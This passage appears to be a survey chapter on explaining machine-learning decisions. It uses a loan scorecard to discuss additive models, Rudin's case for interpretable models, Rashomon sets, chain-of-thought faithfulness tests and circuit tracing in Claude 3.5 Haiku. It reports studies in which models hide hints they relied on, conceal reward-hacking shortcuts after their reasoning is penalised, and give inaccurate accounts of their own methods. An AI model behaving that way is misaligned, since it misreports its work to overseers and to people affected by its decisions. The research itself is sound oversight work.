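| Aged 18 to 24 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. Software chose the items and points by minimising prediction error on past cases plus a penalty for each item.

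A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. A program called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
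4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A generalised additive model adds up one contribution per input, and each contribution can follow a curve. With terms for pairs of inputs, it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is a map of the joint effect of inputs i and j. The bank's formula has this form, with a constant of 20, the straight lines 20a and 10b, and the pair term 30ab.

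Explainable boosting machines, a method from Microsoft Research, learn the curves from data:

1. Fit a very small decision tree that uses only one input.
2. Fit another small tree, using the next input, to the errors that remain, and keep going round the inputs. The trees for each input add up to its curve.
3. Rank the pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and add maps for the best few.

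Suppose the bank's past customers were spread evenly over both inputs. The first two steps would then give 12.5 + 35a + 25b, the same as LIME's wide fit. The third would add 30(a − ½)(b − ½), making the total exactly equal to the bank's formula. An applicant who looked only at the income curve would think that regular income adds 35 points, but for someone with heavy debts, the pair map reduces that gain by 15. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the contributions in these models as exact explanations of individual predictions, which is true only if the reader includes the pair terms.

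### What the formula tells the applicant

With the whole formula, the applicant can work out the score for any combination of inputs. If income is perfectly regular, the score is 40 + 40b, where b is freedom from debt, so b must reach 0.25 for approval. If income is only half regular, the score is 30 + 25b, and b must reach 0.8. The applicant can't work this out from SHAP's −35 and −25, because many other models would produce the same two numbers. Only one model matches the formula, which is the extreme case of the link that Günther and colleagues proved between simple models and informative explanations.

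The formula still shows only how the score is calculated, not what makes people repay. A case from medicine shows that confusing the two can be dangerous.

### The asthma patients who seemed safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

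A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If doctors had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, they would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low.

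The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, in which case the networks would wrongly rate them as low-risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

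Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs, and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. People can therefore use a readable model to spot misleading patterns that an opaque model trained on the same data may also have learned, but they will miss any that the readable model did not learn.

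The curves showed these patterns, but a reader had to know how hospitals treat asthma and what doctors would use the prediction for to see that they were dangerous. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model good for health insurers and says it needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but neither repair is exact. Deleting the term treats asthmatic patients as average, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. Redrawing it means guessing how much higher, because the asthmatic patients in the data usually got that care. Other inputs that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the pattern.

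### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

SHAP would probably have given asthma a negative value in the neural networks too, so the pneumonia case doesn't by itself rule out post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong for a tenth of people, users can't trust it for anyone.

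An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

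This argument is strongest against simple models that imitate complicated ones, as LIME's do. It is weaker against SHAP values, because the −35 and −25 are exact answers to a narrow question. The danger is that people take them as answers to a broader one.

Rudin's main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, with the three rules above, which use only age, sex and prior offences. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of each type of error. The longer form also makes typos more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one typo. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

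The comparison shows that the extra inputs gained little, but COMPAS is a poor example of a model too complicated to read, because its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company disclosed it. Being readable also doesn't make the rule list fair. The list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences, though a defence lawyer can see that and object.

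Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Where simple models run out

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. One network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, and it adds up the weighted similarities to make the prediction. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they derive from. However, a neural network still calculates the similarities, so a person can follow the final sum without knowing why two parts count as alike. For text, Leonelli objects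 that Rudin's advice assumed people could choose their model freely, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

Companies that charge for each prediction have a reason to keep their models secret, because they would lose their income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead. Rudin also argues that if people can game a published model, it is badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. The seasonal worker with twelve equal payments shows how hard this is to achieve, even with an input that predicts repayment well.

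A model can also be simple in form but too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk, and conceded that six terms couldn't fully explain it.

Even ordinary explainable boosting machines are long. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted an average of 3,273 table entries in each, about as many as the 3,415 end points in LightGBM, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found their curves and maps too jagged to check against expert knowledge and replaced them with 15 smooth hills or valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. On bicycle-rental data, this model's typical error was 66 rentals, which was worse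 than the 49 of an explainable boosting machine with pair terms but better than the 100 of one without them.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful inputs. In a 2018 competition on credit data, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. Rudin adds that a readable model helps analysts find faults in their data. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on the same data, while correcting the data improved results significantly.

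Recent tests support Rudin when the alternative is boosted trees. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, explainable boosting machines had a mean AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.909 for LightGBM and 0.908 for XGBoost, both boosted-tree methods. Much shorter models, with about 135 parts, scored 0.898 to 0.900.

Newer opaque models outperform simple ones by a wider margin. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results from November 2026 for TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabArena rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of beating the other method (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

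| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

Kumo-Tabular is one of a new group of neural networks trained in advance to make predictions for unfamiliar tables. Its rating implies it would beat the explainable boosting machine about 99% of the time. LightGBM would do so about 70% of the time, though usually by a small margin. These benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they don't measure the gains Rudin expects from correcting the data.

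The predictive performance lost by using a simple model also varies greatly between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 against XGBoost's 0.716 on one dataset, but 0.476 against 0.942 on another, where 1 is perfect. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method consistently led on yes-or-no outcomes such as default, so a bank would have to try several.

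In one case, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) accepts the use of an opaque model with an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. Explanations of the opaque model recovered most of what the additive model would have shown. That may be enough for an analyst interested in general trends, but an applicant needs the calculation for their own case.

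### Equally good models that disagree

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models often exist. A limited dataset may allow many models that predict almost equally well. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. If L(h) is the error of model h, and h* is the model with the lowest error in its class, the set contains every model in the class for which

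L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin offers this as a theory rather than a proof, and finding the simple model can still take a lot of computation.

But a large set also makes some refusals partly arbitrary. Suppose the bank's formula and the simpler 12.5 + 35a + 25b predict repayment equally well. Our applicant scores 20 under the first and 12.5 under the second, and would be refused under either. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0.2 scores 48 under the first and 52.5 under the second, so whether they get the loan depends on which model the bank chose. Printing the chosen formula wouldn't reveal this.

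*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such disagreement is greatest near decision thresholds and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that some patients' predictions depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

Researchers usually can't list every model in the set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) instead trains many models on resampled data, with different settings and seeds, and keeps the accurate ones.

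Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of more than 17,500 releases to build new scorecards that were similarly accurate. The scorecards agreed about individual prisoners substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case, so having many equally good models doesn't necessarily make a large share of decisions arbitrary. But when the scorecards disagree about a prisoner, the result depends on which one the prisons use.

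Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the scorecards predicts. A bank that did the same would approve anyone whom at least one of its equally good models approved, including the person with a = 1 and b = 0.2. It would lend to more people, some of whom would default. If it raised its threshold to make up for the losses, it would refuse some people its original model would have approved.

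## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A large language model can't be replaced with a scorecard, but it can write an explanation of its decision in ordinary English. If the bank gave our applicant's file to one, it could return a refusal with a paragraph about irregular income and heavy debts. Anyone could read that paragraph and ask follow-up questions about it, but it might not describe what produced the refusal.

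### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each token is to come next, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. This process produces both the chain of thought a model writes before its answer and the reasons it gives afterwards.

In a chain of thought, the model reads the application x, writes the reasoning r, and then writes the answer y with both in view:

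r ~ P(r | x), then y ~ P(y | x, r)

P(r | x) is the probability of r given x, and ~ means that the model picks according to those probabilities. If a user asks for a reason only after seeing the answer, the explanation e comes last:

y ~ P(y | x), then e ~ P(e | x, y)

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. The explanation could still be accurate, because the network can draw on much of the same internal activity when it writes it. But developers mostly train models to predict human text and to give responses that people rate highly, and both kinds of training favor a respectable reason for refusing a loan, even if it wasn't the real one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the answer and the explanation can both change when someone asks the same question again.

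The reasoning a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but it can also leave out a cause. The model still uses the application when it produces the answer, so a detail in the application can affect the answer directly. A detail can also make the reasoning favour refusing the application without being mentioned in it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular option, and keep the cases where the answer switches to that option. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions relying on the hint. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning mentions relying on the hint in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

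Turpin and co-authors introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For example, they attributed an answer to an expert or arranged the sample questions so the correct options followed a pattern. The models' answers changed, but their chains of thought didn't mention why.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six types of hint to test two models trained to reason at length, rather than only when a prompt asks for it. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space didn't explain the omissions. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust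 AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hint while using one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

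| Hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

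These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the grading method. For the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which mostly searched for keywords, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, because reasoning can repeat what the professor thinks without presenting it as a reason. The rates may also understate how often the reasoning is accurate. Each question ran only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, and reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases.

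By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the text a customer would see. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A bank that copies only the final answer into its refusal letter could therefore leave out a cause that appeared in the reasoning.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests are losing their usefulness because the strongest models now rarely follow hints. They cite Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. However, the models that Young tested still followed the hints in 20% to 45% of runs.

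### Details that change a loan decision without appearing in the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to approve or reject loan applications. The applications came in pairs that were meant to differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, religion or writing style. The researchers recorded a detail as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

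In up to 2,500 invented applications, five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the same debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Each explanation would look sensible on its own, so a reader could detect the inconsistency only by comparing them.

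Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended detail. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants. The method found 85% of the preferences the model was told to hide, and correctly set aside all those the model was told to state openly.

Average shifts of a few points are also consistent with the stated financial reasons mattering a great deal. But if religion determined the decision on an application, the applicant would not learn that from the letter.

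### When the model needs the text to reach the answer

The main argument for trusting a chain of thought is that on hard tasks the model may be unable to answer without it. Suppose our applicant's debts are spread over thirty bank statements. A model that can't add them up before it starts writing has to keep a running total in the text, and its final answer depends on that total. If the total wrongly includes another person's car loan, a reader can find the mistake and has good reason to think it affected the decision.

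Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the model probably did not use the written reasoning to reach it. In experiments on Claude models in 2023, the effect of these changes varied greatly between tasks.

More recent evidence also suggests that the reasoning a model writes helps it answer. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but couldn't directly recall about a third of them. When the models reasoned first, they recalled up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly. This doesn't prove that the words themselves matter, because *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible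 in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many leading models also become more accurate when given meaningless filler before answering.

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it. For example, the running total may be essential to the refusal, while the applicant's religion affects how the model judges that total and is never mentioned. A mistake in the written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of a bad reason there is weak evidence that none affected the decision.

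### Penalising what the reasoning mentions

Training can remove even this partial evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

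Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The model didn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

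A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards either. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, not part of any production model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

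A bank's lawyers might want its loan model's reasoning never to mention religion or sex, and its engineers might train the model until it didn't. The bank's records would be cleaner, but its decisions might stay the same, and its auditors would lose a clue. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, often mentioned applicants' demographics and then dismissed them as irrelevant to the loan. That reasoning looks worse than leaving demographics out, but auditors can use it to decide what to test.

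It would be safer to leave the reasoning alone and set requirements for the decisions, for example that changing only an applicant's religion must not change the result. The bank can still edit the letter it sends to the customer, as long as it keeps the original reasoning for auditors.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

People can also judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict what the model will do next, a property called counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

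Suppose the bank's language model makes exactly the same decisions as the formula and gives irregular income as the reason for the refusal. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that regular income would be enough for approval. The reader would make the right prediction if told that fixing either income or debts alone won't be enough.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took records about heart disease, diabetes, income and other subjects, and paired each with a real record that differed in at most two features. Other language models saw the answer to the first record and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

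gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

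Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer worked almost as well, trailing a model's own explanations by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the original's internal workings still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. These explanations may therefore be useful largely because they give a sensible account of how any capable model would judge the case.

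*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how well people could use them to predict a model's answers. Training models to please readers may therefore not make their explanations more informative.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Developers could instead reward models for describing themselves accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing tools for examining neural networks to produce tens of thousands of example explanations. They then trained models to describe in words what their internal features stood for, how changes to their internal activity would affect the output, and which parts of the input had influenced an answer.

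The trained models could describe some cases they hadn't seen in training. A model trained to explain itself also generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This again suggests some self-knowledge, and here the explanations were checked against measurements of the network.

The measurements are also the weak point, because the model learns to reproduce whatever the tools report. If a tool is wrong about which inputs mattered, as SHAP can be when inputs are correlated, the model will learn to give the same misleading account in fluent English. Comparing a model's description of its method with measurements of its internal method is a separate field of research.

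Ordinary training may help too. Mayne and colleagues followed one model, Olmo 3, through the later stages of its training and found signs that its explanations became more predictive of its behaviour. They suggest rewarding models directly for explanations that improve predictions. This reward would not depend on how acceptable an explanation sounds, but a model could earn it by describing its behaviour accurately without describing the causes.

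### Using written reasons for a loan or a diagnosis

For our applicant, the model's reasoning is most useful where it contains claims that someone can check, such as which debts were counted. If the applicant proves a mistake, the bank should run the original and corrected applications several times each, because the answer may vary by chance. Asking the model what it would decide if the applicant had regular income is more reliable than asking why it refused, and running the application with that change is better still.

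A doctor can use a diagnostic model's reasoning in the same way. If the model rules out an infection because the patient has no fever, but the patient does have one, the doctor knows to discount the conclusion. But a doctor who types "I suspect heart failure, do you agree?" has given the model a hint much like the Stanford professor's. The model may agree because of the suggestion and then write a convincing argument from the symptoms, which the doctor could mistake for an independent second opinion. The doctor would do better to ask first without naming a diagnosis, then add the suspicion and see whether the answer changes.

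## Tracing causes inside a neural network and in its training data

A developer with access to a neural network's internal values can change one partway through the calculation and see what happens to the answer, rather than rely on the reasons the network writes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can show how the inputs affect the score, but not which steps inside the model produce that effect. SHAP, for example, gives the same values for any two networks that return the same scores, even if they calculate those scores differently.

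Two networks can compute the bank's formula, 20 + 20a + 10b + 30ab, in different ways that no method using only inputs and scores can tell apart. Network A first computes m = ab, then adds 20 + 20a + 10b + 30m. Network B first computes k = 20 + 30b, the number of points regular income is worth to someone with those debts, then adds 20 + 10b + ak.

### Copying one internal value from one run to another

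Activation patching can tell them apart. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs that get different outputs, and save the internal values (activations) from both runs.
2. Run it again on one of the inputs, but overwrite one internal value with the value from the other run.
3. Let the rest of the calculation carry on as usual, and measure how much the output changes.

Here are the results of copying values from the ideal customer, who scores 80, into the run of our applicant, who scores 20.

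| Network | Value in the applicant's run | Value copied in | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m = 0 | m = 1 | 50 |
| B | k = 20 | k = 50 | 20 |

In network A, the copied value accounts for 30 of the 60 points between the two customers' scores. In network B, it changes nothing, because the network multiplies k by the applicant's income regularity, which is zero. But if the applicant's k replaces the ideal customer's in network B, the ideal customer's score falls from 80 to 50. A researcher who patched in only one direction could miss this effect.

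Patching has some of the same problems as SHAP. The patched run of network A has a = 0, b = 0 and ab = 1, which no real applicant could produce. Large networks may also contain several parts that do the same job, so disabling one has little effect even though the network normally uses it. Someone also has to know which of perhaps millions of values to copy and what that value represents.

### Concepts that people choose in advance

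Early methods started from concepts people already had. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction that separates them, v, represents stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score. These are the pictures for which ∇h(x)·v > 0, where h(x) is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations x.

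Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV suggested that it was giving weight to a type of tiny bulge in the blood vessels more typical of moderate disease. A doctor can understand that explanation and disagree with it. But TCAV tests only concepts for which someone has chosen to collect examples, and if the example pictures of stripes also tend to contain grass, the direction computed from them may partly represent grass.

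Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, build the concepts into the network. The first part predicts features such as bone spurs from a knee X-ray, and the second part grades the arthritis from those predictions alone. If the network reports a bone spur that isn't there, a doctor can correct the prediction and get a new grade, which amounts to patching a named value. However, someone must label the concepts in the training images. The predictions can also carry extra information, so the second part may learn to treat a spur score of 0.7 differently from 0.9 for reasons unrelated to spurs.

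### Letting a second network find the features

Researchers who don't know which concepts to look for could inspect individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes a list of activations x from the original model, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from z:

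z = ReLU(Wx + c), x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, c and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

so it penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many entries at once. Each entry of z is an internal feature. To name it, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and if these are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but doesn't show how one feature produces another. To trace those links, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns to predict the output of the neuron layers rather than copy activations. Each feature reads from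 one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then replace the original neurons with these features to get a "replacement model".

### Building and checking an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how the features produced one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, fixed.
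2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the neurons. Wherever their output differs from the original's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. Calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is how active s is and w is the total strength of the direct paths from s to t. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and the strength is 0.5, the edge is 2. With attention fixed, the total input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.
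4. Remove the features and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by a fifth.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand, and label the groups.

With the error nodes included, the outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

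### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

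The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers labelled these groups of features before testing them. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

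They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and only those features had been changed. An attribution to the words of the prompt could only have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered.

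The test is less demanding than it looks, though. Researchers usually set the suppressed features to a negative value, which is a bigger change than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The experiments also mostly check whether large groups of features have effects in the expected direction, not whether each feature affects every other as strongly as the graph predicts.

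### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get about 92. The other used only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

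When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the graph. They traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same features as before. They propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that left it with no access to its own method.

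Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column while its estimate of the answer's size stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore describes the general method well but does not predict every result.

The model also used the last-digit table in tasks that weren't posed as sums, which its account of carrying the 1 doesn't reveal. For example, the journal *Polymer* began around 1960, and the model used the same feature to work out that volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

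### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say even these show only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement model is also a rough copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in an 18-layer research model with 10 million features and left out the error nodes, the most likely next word matched the original's in half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy words and words the original got wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a replacement model with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22%. When the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably after many layers.

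Some failures come from holding attention fixed. In one test, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. According to the graph, it answered B because a feature for text following "(B)" was active. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step relied on attention. A language model that reads thirty bank statements to find the applicant's debts would probably depend heavily on attention too. In another case, someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters, and the graph showed almost nothing but error nodes for those words.

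*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related problem in other work on such circuits. Circuits small enough for researchers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone fully reproduced the behaviour. The interpretable part also relied on the error nodes, which nobody had interpreted, since removing them severely disrupted the model.

### Different training runs find different features

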